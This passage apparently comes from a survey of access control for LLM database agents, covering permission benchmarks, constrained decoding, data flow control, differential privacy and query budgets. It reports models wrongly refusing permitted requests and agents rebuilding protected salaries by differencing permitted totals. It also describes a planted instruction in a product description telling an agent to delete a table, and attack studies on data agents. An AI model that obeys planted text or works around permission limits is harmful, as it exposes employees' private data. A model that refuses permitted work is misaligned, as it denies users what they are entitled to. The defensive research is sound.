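| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 | 2.8 / 9.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 | 26.0 / 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Coder (2025) | 33.6 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 0.1 | 45.2 / 2.8 | 50.3 / 0.9 |

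The stronger models did quite well on rules about rows, but they wrongly refused nearly a tenth of all requests. DeepSeek V3.2-Coder rarely refused anything, and some models specialised in SQL did even worse. Snowflake's Arctic-R1-7B broke the rules on 65% of BIRD requests. That is about as bad as a model that never refused, since about 65% of the BIRD combinations should have been refused.

These rates overstate how much data would leak. GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each run of the BIRD test, but in about 126 of them it used only permitted columns. In those cases, it answered a different question when it should have said that it couldn't answer. Such answers are misleading, like the false company average, but they reveal nothing forbidden. However, the benchmark contains only ordinary questions, with no planted text meant to trick the models.

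All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better. The violation rate of OpenAI's small models on Spider fell from 17% (GPT-4o-mini) to 3.6% (GPT-5-mini) in about a year. But on LiveSQLBench, which has the largest and most realistic databases of the three benchmarks, the lowest violation rate was still 13%.

Fei and Yang also tried some common fixes. Showing the model only the columns its role may use cut DeepSeek V3.2-Coder's violation rate on BIRD from 50% to 40% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 13% to 27%. When the forbidden columns were no longer listed, GPT-5-mini tried to use them about twice as often, and it more often answered from the remaining columns when it should have refused. Extra training on examples of permitted and forbidden requests cut one Llama-based model's violation rate on Spider from 50% to 6%, but the model went from refusing no requests to wrongly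 refusing 20% of all requests. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models and hurt others.

A separate check of the finished query works better than a single instruction. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on similar data. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini alone caught 76% of the requests it should have refused. When one step wrote the SQL and another compared it with the permissions, the system caught 95%. About a fifth of the two-step system's refusals were mistakes. Longer policies made every approach less reliable.

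None of these figures is good enough to justify replacing the check in the database, and Fei and Yang don't suggest replacing it. When the database enforces the rules, a forbidden query fails instead of returning forbidden data. The model's understanding of permissions still affects how useful the assistant is, because an assistant that keeps writing forbidden queries will keep producing errors when a permitted query might have answered the question.

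### Blocking forbidden columns while the model writes

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, July 2026) describes PCC-SQL, a system that checks access while a language model writes the query. The model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and scores every possible next token at each step. PCC-SQL tracks the model's position in the query. When the next token would name a column, PCC-SQL sets the score of every forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

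The rules can depend on how a query uses a column. An administrator can make a column public, hide it completely, allow it only in conditions, or allow it only inside a count, sum or average. If the salary column were allowed only inside these calculations, the agent could ask for the team's average salary but couldn't list what each person earns. Hiding the column completely would block both queries.

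PCC-SQL produced no violations in tests with three open models on three benchmarks. On the two benchmarks with all four kinds of rule, it returned a permitted query that ran for between 49% and 89% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. But a query that runs can still return the wrong result. With the largest model, only 48% of the answerable questions on one benchmark got the right result, and 18% on the other.

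For comparison, Miyamoto and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, the same rules in its prompt. It broke them on 20% of questions in one benchmark and 18% in the other. When software pointed out each violation and let the model try again up to three times, the rates fell to 0.5% and 5%. Because the software had to detect a violation before asking for another attempt, it could presumably have blocked the remaining bad queries too. PCC-SQL's advantage over an ordinary checker is therefore less in safety than in finding a permitted query more often, in one pass and with little overhead.

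The method needs access to the model's token scores, so it can't be added to a commercial model that a company reaches only through an API. It covers basic SQL but leaves out several features that analysts use, such as window functions, which calculate running totals and rankings. It also has a weakness that Stonebraker and Wong pointed out in 1974. If the rules allow salaries inside an average and names in a condition, the agent can learn one person's salary by asking for the average salary of people with that name.

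### What a permitted query leaves open

When the query carries the right identity, the account has no exemption and the policy is correct, no wording of the query should return another team's rows to the manager's assistant. This holds however weak the model is, and even if an attacker's email has completely taken it over. The remaining gaps in the database are narrow, and database engineers can find and close gaps of this kind. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that checks on links between tables bypass row policies, which can reveal that a hidden row exists. It also describes a race condition. If an administrator lowers a user's rights and changes a row in the same transaction, a query already running can return the new row under the old rights.

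The guarantee ends when the rows leave the database, so it doesn't cover the earlier case where the manager's assistant leaks her team's overtime in a reply to a supplier. A stricter row policy wouldn't help, because she is entitled to all eight rows. But she asked only for the total, which the agent could have given her without receiving any names. A row policy controls which rows a query may use, but it can't require the query to return only their sum.

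## Can the database check how records combine into an answer?

Suppose the company lets every employee ask the assistant about overtime, provided that every figure it gives covers at least three people. Row-level security can't enforce this rule because it controls which rows a query may use, not how many people a figure covers. Researchers at Columbia University have developed a way for databases to enforce such rules, called Data Flow Control. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) presented a prototype called FlowGuard in December 2025, and *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) presented a fuller system called Passant in June 2026.

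### Why permissions are not enough

An administrator sets ordinary permissions on tables, columns and rows before anyone asks a question. Employees need access to the overtime column to get the sales team's total, but that access also lets them look up a colleague's overtime. Allowing the column only inside a sum, as PCC-SQL can, blocks direct lookups, but an employee could still get a colleague's overtime by summing only that person's records.

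The same query can also be harmless one month and revealing the next, because the number of people included in each figure depends on the rows the database finds when it runs the query. If two of the company's three lawyers leave, the legal team's overtime total becomes the third lawyer's overtime, even though nobody has changed the query or the permissions.

Some rules instead let a person read every row but restrict what she may do with the rows together. Summers and colleagues cite a US law, the Every Student Succeeds Act, that requires schools to report test scores separately by ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, so an average that mixes these groups can break the law. Summers and Wu give the example of a hospital where a doctor may read customer profiles and health records but may combine them only if the patient has consented.

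### Tracing an answer back to its rows

A result's provenance is the record of which source rows contributed to it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) showed how to write provenance as a polynomial, using ordinary algebra without subtraction. FlowGuard and Passant build on this idea.

Take a table of staff and a table of overtime payments, with a label for each row.

| Staff row | id | name | team |
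|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | Ana | Sales |
| s2 | 2 | Ben | Sales |
| s3 | 3 | Cara | Sales |
| s4 | 4 | Dev | Legal |

| Overtime row | staff_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 200 |
| t2 | 2 | 150 |
| t3 | 3 | 100 |
| t4 | 4 | 300 |
| t5 | 4 | 100 |
| t6 | 4 | 80 |

An employee asks for each team's total. The database first joins the tables, matching each payment to the person who earned it. Multiplication stands for a join, so Ana's joined row is s1·t1, which exists only because both of its source rows exist. The database then groups the joined rows by team and adds up the amounts. Addition stands for the grouping:

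- Sales, 450: s1·t1 + s2·t2 + s3·t3
- Legal, 480: s4·t4 + s4·t5 + s4·t6

Each total combines three joined rows, but the legal team's polynomial contains only one row from the staff table. The team's total of 480 is therefore Dev's overtime alone.

Addition also represents alternative ways of reaching the same result. If the employee asks only which teams worked overtime, Legal has the same polynomial as before, but any one of its three products is enough to put Legal on the list. Older methods recorded only which rows contributed, not how those rows combined. Green and colleagues give an example of two results that both involve rows *r* and *s*, where one can come from *r* alone and the other from *s* alone, a difference that matters to anyone who distrusts *r*.

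A database can also compute the same answer in different ways. It might add up each person's payments before joining the tables, which would give Legal the polynomial s4·(t4 + t5 + t6). A rule that counted labels would find six in the first version and four in this one, so its result would depend on how the database optimized the query for speed. Data Flow Control avoids this by defining its rules on the expanded form, which is a list of products without brackets.

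### A minimum group size, clause by clause

FlowGuard's published example withholds figures that rest on fewer than three people from users with a public role. Here it is with the payroll example's staff table in place of the original one, and with "Public" as the role of an ordinary employee:

```
POLICY OVER staff
DIMENSION users
CONSTRAINT users.id = current_user
  AND NOT (users.role = 'Public'
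           AND count(distinct staff.id) < 3)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

- `POLICY OVER staff` applies the rule to every query that reads the staff table. The administrator writes it once, without knowing what the agent will ask.
- `DIMENSION users` lets the rule look something up in another table, even if the agent's query doesn't mention that table.
- `CONSTRAINT` sets the test that each row of the answer must pass. It finds the current user's entry, then rejects the row if that user has the public role and fewer than three different people contributed. Without the word `distinct`, Dev's three payments would count as three people.
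- `ON FAIL KILL ROW` removes only the rows that fail, so the employee gets the sales total but not the legal one. `KILL QUERY` would cancel the whole query with an error.

As with row-level security, an agent that sees no row for Legal may report that the lawyers worked no overtime. In *Data Flow Control* (2026), a blog post from Columbia's DAPLab, the agent gets a warning when a rule removes a row.

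Passant's language can also restrict what an agent writes. Summers and Wu describe a tax assistant that reads a table of receipts and fills in a table of business expenses. One rule stops it from claiming more than 50% of a meal. Another requires every expense to come from a receipt with the same number, so the agent can't invent expenses. Access control wouldn't enforce the meal limit, because the agent has to read every receipt. An ordinary check on the expenses table wouldn't either, because it can't refer to the category in the receipts table.

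Several commercial databases already have a setting for minimum group size. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* gives an example with six mountains and a minimum of three. A query for the average height in each state returns an average for New Hampshire's three peaks, but combines Vermont's two and Massachusetts's one into an unnamed group. Snowflake counts rows by default, so Dev's three payments would meet the minimum. To count people instead, the administrator has to name the column that identifies them, as Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* explains. BigQuery counts distinct people or other units, according to Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules*, and AWS allows any minimum from 2 to 100,000, according to its *Minimum aggregation thresholds*. The Columbia work is new mainly because it covers this rule and many others in one language.

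A minimum of three also doesn't guarantee privacy. If Ana had earned 440 of the sales team's 450 in overtime, the total would nearly reveal her amount. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, a study of thresholds for published statistics, found no best threshold and showed that a higher one can sometimes increase the risk of disclosure.

### Enforcing the rule without storing provenance

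It can be slow to apply such a rule by computing the polynomial for every result and then checking it. The polynomial for a company-wide total has a term for every payment, and Summers and Wu report that recording provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. FlowGuard and Passant avoid building the polynomial. To check the minimum-group rule, the database only has to count the different staff rows the polynomial would contain, which it can do while it adds up the overtime.

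Suppose the agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT staff.team, SUM(overtime.amount)
FROM staff
JOIN overtime ON overtime.staff_id = staff.id
GROUP BY staff.team;
```

For an ordinary employee, the database in effect runs this instead:

```sql
SELECT staff.team, SUM(overtime.amount)
FROM staff
JOIN overtime ON overtime.staff_id = staff.id
GROUP BY staff.team
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT staff.id) >= 3;
```

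The full rewrite also looks up the user's role. It resembles Stonebraker and Wong's query modification, but the condition it adds applies to finished groups rather than individual rows.

Queries that group data several times are harder to check. Passant attaches a small value to each row as the database reads it, then combines these values according to the polynomial, multiplying at a join and adding at a grouping. For a count of distinct people, the value is a set of ids, and both operations merge the sets. The same method handles sums, averages and maximums. It fails for some rules that combine values from two tables, because the database may have summarised one table before joining it to the other. Passant then uses a slower method for that part of the query.

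Passant works with existing products because it rewrites queries before they reach the database. But the company has to make sure every query goes through Passant, since an agent connected directly to the database would bypass the rules.

### Withholding text that nobody has checked

Summers and colleagues also propose a policy against prompt injection. In their example, a merchant hides an instruction to delete the users table in the description of a matcha tea, and an agent that is summarising products obeys it. To prevent this, they give every table a column called `sanitized`. The value is false for anything a user or an agent writes, and becomes true only after a check, such as a person's approval or a search for suspicious patterns. For a table of support tickets, the policy would be:

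```
POLICY OVER support_tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The function `bool_and` returns true only if every contributing row has the mark. In the Supabase demonstration, this policy would have withheld the attacker's ticket, so the agent would never have read the instructions in it. Rewording the query or joining the ticket to another table would have made no difference.

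The protection depends on somebody setting the mark correctly. A pattern search will miss some instructions in ordinary English, and if an employee has to read every ticket first, the assistant saves much less work. The agent must also be unable to change the mark, because a misled agent could otherwise approve an attacker's text.

Even with accurate marks, the policy removes useful rows. A developer who asks for the latest tickets gets only those that someone has already checked, and the newest tickets are the least likely to have been checked. If she asks how many tickets arrived this month, one unchecked ticket removes the count, even though a number can't carry an attacker's instructions. Summers and colleagues call the policy conservative. They measured speed but did not test the policy against attacks.

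### Speed, and a comparison with language models

Summers and colleagues tested FlowGuard's speed on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries for comparing databases. They chose queries that read the benchmark's table of order lines and added one rule, which removed any result that drew on fewer than 1,500 of the table's rows. They compared FlowGuard with two systems that record provenance, GProM (which rewrites queries) and SmokedDuck (a modified version of the DuckDB database). FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries, and the other two systems' overhead was at least ten times as large.

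Passant's main test used ten times as much data and a rule that every result passed, so Passant couldn't save time by discarding rows. On DuckDB, it added less than 10% to the running time of every query except one. That query asked only whether a matching row existed, and Passant had to make the database find all the matches. An approach that rewrote queries to record provenance added 2,000% to 75,000% to the running time in the worst cases. Across five databases, queries with Passant's rule ran slightly faster on average than queries without it. A million rules that differed only in their thresholds added no more running time than one rule, because Passant can merge them and check only the strictest.

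These results make speed a weak objection to such rules, at least for the kinds of query that Passant supports.

Summers and Wu also tested whether a language model could do the checking. Using 13 TPC-H queries, they gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a query, a simple rule and the first 100 rows of the result. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Data Environments* that the models reached an F1 score of only 0.4 out of 1, a measure that reflects both missed violations and false alarms. But this is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because a typical rule limited the average quantity in the source rows, which the models couldn't see.

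GPT-5.2 did much better when it had to check changes to an item's status. Summers and Wu gave it the permitted changes and 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke the rules. GPT-5.2 and Passant both stopped every forbidden update and allowed all the others, though Passant was about a hundred times faster. In DAPLab's test of the tax rule on meals, no model setting got more than half of ten queries right, and GPT-5.5 got half right by rejecting all ten. Ten queries is a very small test, but the models plausibly did badly because a checker outside the database can't reliably tell which rows produced a result.

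### The edge of the database

Passant doesn't yet support negation, as in a request for employees with no overtime, because researchers haven't agreed on how to write the provenance of something that is absent. It also doesn't support recursion, and it checks each query separately. *Automatic Enforcement of Data Use Policies with DataLawyer* (Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu, 2015) describes an older system that could take earlier queries into account when enforcing the terms of use that come with data. According to Summers and Wu, DataLawyer more than doubles the running time of every query when it records provenance.

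A rule can therefore fail to apply when an agent works in two steps. The tax rule on meals applies when a query reads receipts and writes expenses. If the agent first copies the receipts into a temporary table and then fills in the expenses from that table, the second query doesn't read receipts, so the rule doesn't apply. DAPLab lists this as a problem to solve next.

More seriously, the rules stop working when data leaves the database, as row-level security does. A minimum group size would help when the payroll manager wants only her team's overtime total, because it would keep the eight individual amounts out of the agent's context. But the rule has to let those amounts through when she needs them to check someone's pay. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that database provenance is not enough once an agent moves results between Python, files, prompts and other services.

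*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, September 2026) extended the idea to tool calls. The system stores what each tool returns as rows in a table and treats each new tool call as an attempt to add a row. If a user asks a shopping agent to buy the same shirt again, a rule can require the product number to come from the user's order history, which prevents a planted advertisement from getting the agent to buy diet pills instead. When a call fails the check, the agent receives an explanation and can try again.

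They tested this on AgentDyn, a harder extension of AgentDojo, a widely used suite of agent tasks with prompt injections planted in tool results. With the open model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. With the explanations, the agent completed 6.5 percentage points more tasks than with no defence, but when a failed check simply ended the task, it completed 36 points fewer.

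That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the AgentDyn test used only one style of attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules for each task, guided by a few examples that the researchers had corrected. AgentDyn also puts planted instructions in the same documents as information the agent needs, so a rule about sources can't separate them. In those cases, the system uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions, and the model can be wrong.

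The extended system still mostly checks individual calls, much as Passant checks individual queries. Neither check would catch an agent that subtracts one permitted total from another to find a single person's overtime. Snowflake warns of a similar limit in its own minimum group sizes and recommends them for partners the data's owner already trusts to some extent.

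## What can an agent work out from answers that were each allowed?

Suppose the company lets employees see other teams' pay only as totals covering at least three people. An employee asks the assistant for the design team's total pay, and the database returns 492,000 for six people. She then asks for the total excluding anyone who joined this year, and gets 410,000 for five people. The one designer who joined this year therefore earns the difference, 82,000. Neither query named anyone, and both met the minimum group size.

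Statisticians call this differencing, and an agent can do it without anyone meaning harm. If the employee asks what this year's hiring added to the design team's pay, the direct query fails because it covers only one person. A capable agent may work around the error by running the two permitted queries and reporting the difference. The database logs only two ordinary totals, because the subtraction happens in the model's context, outside the database's control.

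### Why the obvious repairs fail

A database could refuse totals that cover nearly everyone as well as totals that cover very few people. In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how to get round such limits with a tracker, a large group that pads out a query about one person. Suppose an employee wants to know what Dev, a lawyer, earns. She asks for four totals:

| Group | Total pay |
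|---|---|
| Everyone in London | 6,000,000 |
| Everyone outside London | 4,000,000 |
| Everyone who is in London or is Dev | 6,000,000 |
| Everyone who is outside London or is Dev | 4,070,000 |

Together, the first two totals count Dev once, and the last two count Dev twice. The last two add up to 70,000 more than the first two, so Dev earns 70,000. Every group is large, and the employee doesn't need to know where Dev works. This kind of tracker can work whenever the minimum group is no more than a quarter of the table, and a higher minimum would make the database almost useless.

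Another safeguard is to give approximate answers. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied this in 2003, using a table that records one yes-or-no secret for each of *n* people, such as whether they have had a disciplinary warning. A user asks how many people in each of many random groups have had a warning, and the database adds an error to each count. If the errors stay well below the square root of *n*, the user can work out almost everyone's secret from a manageable number of answers. For 10,000 employees the square root is 100, so rounding each count to the nearest ten would probably not protect them.

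A database could also record each user's queries and refuse the next one if its answer would reveal somebody's value. This is called query auditing, but a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Cara is 90,000, and a user who knows this asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If the answer is lower than 90,000, it would reveal that Cara earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. The user can work out that this is the only reason to refuse, and so still learns Cara's salary.

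In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides from the past queries, the past answers and the new query, without looking at the new answer. The user could have predicted the decision, so they learn nothing from a refusal. However, the auditor has to refuse whenever any plausible answer would be revealing, so it would refuse the question about Ana and Ben even if Ana earned 90,000 and the answer was harmless.

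### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect an answer. The database adds random noise, and it chooses the amount so that each possible answer is almost as likely whether or not that person is in the table. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of a table that differ by one person, let *M* be the noisy calculation, and let *S* be any set of possible answers. The calculation is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every *S*,

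Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing Dev's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Smaller values protect people better and need more noise.

The noise also depends on how much one person can change the true answer. One person changes a headcount by at most 1, so the standard method at ε = 0.1 gives an average error of 10. One person can change a pay total by much more. If the company counts no salary above 200,000, the average error at ε = 0.1 is 2 million. A finance director could accept that error on a 500 million payroll, where it is 0.4% of the total. But it is four times the design team's total, so the employee who subtracted two such totals would get a meaningless number.

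Each answer reveals a little, and the privacy losses add up. Two answers at ε each can multiply the likelihood by e^ε twice, which gives e^(2ε), so *k* answers have a total loss of at most *k* × ε. Twenty answers at 0.1 have a total loss of up to 2, which means they can multiply the likelihood by up to about 7.4, compared with 1.105 for one answer. The database can set a limit on the total loss in advance and stop answering a user who reaches it. For long series of answers, mathematicians have proved limits that grow more slowly but have a small chance of failing.

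The same guarantee makes differential privacy unsuitable for looking up one record. When the payroll manager asks for Dev's bank account number, a useful answer depends entirely on Dev's row, which is what differential privacy is designed to prevent. Differential privacy suits an agent that reports headcounts and averages over large groups. An agent that answers customers' questions about their own orders needs exact records, so the company has to rely on access control to protect them.

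Agents also tend to repeat queries, because they retry failed steps and rephrase questions. If the database adds fresh noise each time, the errors average out. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker's error in reconstructing the protected values fell from 2.8% to 0.6% as queries accumulated at a moderate privacy setting. When the system added noise to the underlying values once and reused the noisy values, the error stayed at about 2.9%. Reusing a noisy answer also consumes no more of the privacy budget, which helps honest users.

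For agents, the harder problem is tracking total disclosure over a whole session. Lahjouji and Colaco found that leaks through combined answers and through inference over a session had the least protection of the risks they surveyed. Differential privacy can bound the total privacy loss over a series of statistics. But a typical agent also looks up exact rows, searches documents and writes notes, and Lahjouji and Colaco found no method for combining the protections on all these steps into one guarantee.

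### How often data agents fall for it

In a June 2026 security study, Wang and colleagues identified eight weaknesses in agents that analyse data. One is that the agents check each query alone and never track what the answers disclose together. They also choose between conflicting sources without a clear rule, don't verify where content came from, issue queries without reliable cost limits, misread differences between SQL and Python, and continue chains of queries with no stopping rule. In long sessions they can lose track of security policies, and many connect through an account with broader rights than the user's.

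The researchers turned these weaknesses into 14 kinds of attack and wrote 25 versions of each. They ran the attacks on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and, in May 2026, on Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. Including some reruns on other models, they ran 3,075 tests. In two of the 14 kinds, the user tried to rebuild protected data from permitted queries. In one, the user planned the queries and asked for one answer at a time. In the other, the user gave the agent a single broad objective and the agent planned the queries.

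When the user planned the series, the attack succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. When the agent planned it, the attack succeeded in 20% to 40% of attempts on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and 4% on Databricks, which was a single success. The two commercial products, BigQuery and Databricks, were much more vulnerable to planted misleading evidence, which succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in two of the other tests.

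The choice of model made a large difference. Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on DB-GPT with four models:

| Model | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

Three of the models rarely carried out the whole reconstruction but more often answered the steps one at a time, possibly because a broad objective reveals what the user is after, while a request for one more total looks like ordinary work. More capable models have appeared since and may detect more of these series of requests.

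These figures don't isolate the effect of the eighth weakness. The researchers classed both attacks as also exploiting accounts with too many rights, so some successes may not have required combining answers. They also tested the commercial products with default settings. A BigQuery customer who had switched on minimum group sizes or differential privacy might have got different results.

### Training a model to notice a series

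*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to recognise when a series of questions would together reveal protected information. The model receives the database's structure, the security rules in plain language, the earlier questions and queries, and the new question. It reasons about whether the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would break a rule, and then either refuses or writes the SQL. For example, one rule forbids learning which students have a learning disability, even though a user may ask about names and about disabilities separately.

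Real examples of such conversations are scarce, so the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, generate them. They defined nine unsafe patterns, including complementary queries like the two pay totals, gradual narrowing to one person, and sorting to expose the highest or lowest value. They also made harmless versions by changing the query that an attack depended on. They trained the models first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse responses. The pairs taught the models to judge safety and write correct SQL at the same time.

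The trained Llama 3 8B correctly classified 84.6% of the 540 conversations in ShieldSQL as safe or unsafe, up from 52.4% before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, classified 79.1% correctly. The trained model caught 96% of the series built on complementary queries, but it wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

The ShieldSQL test favours the trained model, because the researchers built the test and the training data by the same process. On SecureSQL, an older test by another team, the model's accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 64.4%, and GPT-4o got 60.2%. Both tests have only two possible verdicts, so 64.4% is not far above guessing. Liu and colleagues also used a score that subtracts points for unsafe and wrong answers, and every system they tested this way, including their own, scored below zero.

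Today's leading models would probably score well above GPT-4o, and the training method might improve them too. A model can also detect things that simple counting can't, such as two totals that differ by one new hire. But like other checks that rely on a model, this one is more useful as a warning system alongside fixed limits than as a replacement for them.

### FactGate and the cumulative budget

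*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that sets fixed limits on what an agent can draw from a database during one task. A person approves the task, and the approval includes three budgets. The result budget limits how many different values the agent receives. The dependency budget limits how many different source rows and cells its answers rely on, so a one-line average over a million rows uses a lot of it. The outcome budget limits how many different conditions the agent tests and how many different successful queries it runs.

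FactGate counts only facts that are new to the task. Wu gives an example with a five-row table, shown here with payroll names. The agent first asks for the names and pay of everyone in sales, which is three people.

| Request | New result facts | New dependency facts | New outcome facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and pay of the sales team | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The same names and the same pay, as two separate queries | 0 | 0 | 2 |
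| A page showing two of the three people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first query with a minimum pay added | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The first query again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first query returns six cells. It relies on four facts about each of the three people (the row, the team, the name and the pay), which makes twelve dependency facts. Its two outcome facts are the condition "team is sales" and the query with its result. If the budgets were 6 cells, 12 dependency facts and 7 outcome facts, these requests would use them up exactly, and FactGate would refuse a query about another team.

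FactGate runs each query alongside a companion query that identifies the source facts, both on the same frozen version of the data. It holds back the result while it compares these facts with the task's ledger. If the new facts fit all three budgets, FactGate records them and then releases the result. Otherwise it refuses the whole query and records no facts, though the attempt counts towards a separate limit on requests. An agent shares its ledger with any agents it delegates work to, so splitting up the work doesn't increase the budgets.

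The gateway doesn't detect differencing. Under its rules, the design team's two totals would use 2 result facts, 23 dependency facts and 4 outcome facts, which most useful budgets would allow. Wu says that FactGate limits the facts it releases, not what someone can infer from them. An outcome budget of 3 would block the second total, but it would also block almost any second question.

### What the budget stopped

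Wu replayed a fixed series of 100 queries on a ten-row table of expenses. PostgreSQL's row-level security answered all 100, as it should, since each was permitted. FactGate, with budgets set at 70% of the distinct facts in the series, answered 36 and released nothing more. Simpler limits on the number of rows or queries eventually let the agent draw on all 18 dependency facts in every query order Wu tried, whereas FactGate never released more than 12.

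A second test used a real agent, a coding assistant running Claude models, which had no information about the budgets. In one task, it had to list receipts of at least 1,000 and count all the department's receipts. It succeeded in all nine runs with FactGate and all nine without. In each run with FactGate, the tool refused the agent's first attempt to list every receipt, so the agent asked only for the large ones. The refusal added one step and kept unnecessary data out of the agent's context.

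In the other task, the agent had to find the department's largest expense, which was 1,910, using only counts. It could ask how many expenses exceeded some amount, then halve the range and ask again. With row-level security alone, it made about twenty queries and typically narrowed the answer to a range less than 1 wide. With FactGate, it got six answers before the budget stopped it. The remaining range was 625 wide in seven of the nine runs and at least 6,250 wide in the other two.

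That protection depends on a tight budget. Each new threshold uses two outcome facts, so the default outcome budget of 128 allows 64 of these questions, enough to find any 64-bit number exactly. Of the eight budget sizes Wu simulated on a separate reporting task, the smallest that allowed all 23 legitimate queries was twice the recommended size. In the expense test, doubling the budget was also the first step that let the search find the secret exactly. Wu warns against generalising from one task and one secret, but the results show that there may be little room between a budget too small for the work and one too large for safety.

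Refusals also leak information, as Kenthapadi and colleagues' work would predict. Each refusal shows that a query's new facts didn't fit within the limit, and FactGate's default settings allow up to 128 refusals per task. When FactGate answers, it also reports how many facts were new, which can reveal how much two groups overlap. Wu adds that the time a refusal takes might depend on the hidden data, but the tests were inconclusive.

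FactGate is also slow and accepts only a limited form of SQL. Queries took 22 to 144 times as long as in PostgreSQL alone, though most finished within half a second and the slowest typically took under four seconds. It accepted 22 of 40 new queries that a Claude model wrote without knowing the limits, and none of the 22 queries in the TPC-H benchmark. It rejects subqueries, division and conditions joined by "or", among other things. It answers from periodic snapshots of the data, so the agent doesn't see changes made since the last one. Wu, who built the system, ran all these tests on one laptop-class machine, and nobody has yet reported using it at a company.

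FactGate counts every fact equally, whether it is a bank account number or the name of a team. *PlanTwin* (2026) instead weights each field in its budget by how easily it could identify someone, and stops releasing details about an object before their total weight exceeds that object's limit. Weighting is closer to what people care about, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the designers don't present the limit as a guarantee against inference.

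### Pooled answers

Two employees could each ask for one of the design team's totals and then compare them, and neither one's history would contain both. FactGate has this gap because each separately approved task gets its own ledger, so two approved tasks double what their owners can learn together. Wu relies on the people who approve tasks to notice when someone splits one objective across several tasks. A task approved after the next frozen copy of the data is made also starts with a fresh ledger, even if the data hasn't changed.

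A single ledger for the whole company would close the gap, but ordinary work would soon fill the ledger, and one busy analyst could use up everyone's allowance. Better accounting can make a shared budget last somewhat longer. Wu reran an experiment with DProvDB, a differentially private system that keeps a budget for each analyst and deducts less for overlapping queries. With the same total budget, DProvDB answered up to 571 queries, while a simple method answered 35.

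Agents that work in a chain can pool information without any user planning it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that each have private data and a limit on how much their output may reveal about it. Even if every agent stays within its limit, the final output can reveal much more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones passed on.

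Some evidence suggests that slow accumulation isn't the main danger. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked disclosures in 970 conversations between agents over 20 turns. It found 311 first-time disclosures of protected values in the agents' behaviour towards each other, 188 of them between the first and third turns. A budget that took effect only late in a session would have missed most of these. But the study counted disclosures of protected values, so it doesn't show how quickly someone could work out a salary from permitted totals.

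### Outside knowledge

The employee could identify the 82,000 salary only because she knew who had joined this year. She could have learned that from a welcome email, which would not appear in any record of her database queries. With more outside knowledge, she needs fewer answers. If five of the team's six designers have told her what they earn, she can work out the sixth salary from the team's salary total alone. An agent is well placed to make such connections because it may read the company's mail and staff directory in the same context as the query results.

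An auditor or a ledger that covers only the database can't account for any of this. Differential privacy can, which is its greatest advantage over the other methods. Its inequality compares the answers the table would give with and without one person's record, so it holds whatever else the user knows. People can still learn general facts. If the statistics show that every trainee earns about 35,000, anyone who knows that Ben is a trainee can guess his pay, but they could have made the same guess if his record had never been in the table.

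### Long tasks

Any fixed privacy budget eventually stops honest work, because an analyst who prepares the same pay report every month will use it up. If the company renews the budget each month, total disclosure over the years has no limit. The analyst from earlier who studies five years of pay would need a dependency budget so large that it would hardly restrict a misled agent.

Budgets work better for tasks with small, predictable needs. When the payroll manager asks her assistant only to sort her mail, the company can set that task's budget for payroll data to zero, so a planted instruction can't make the assistant fetch any salaries.

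## Can security labels follow data after the agent has read it?

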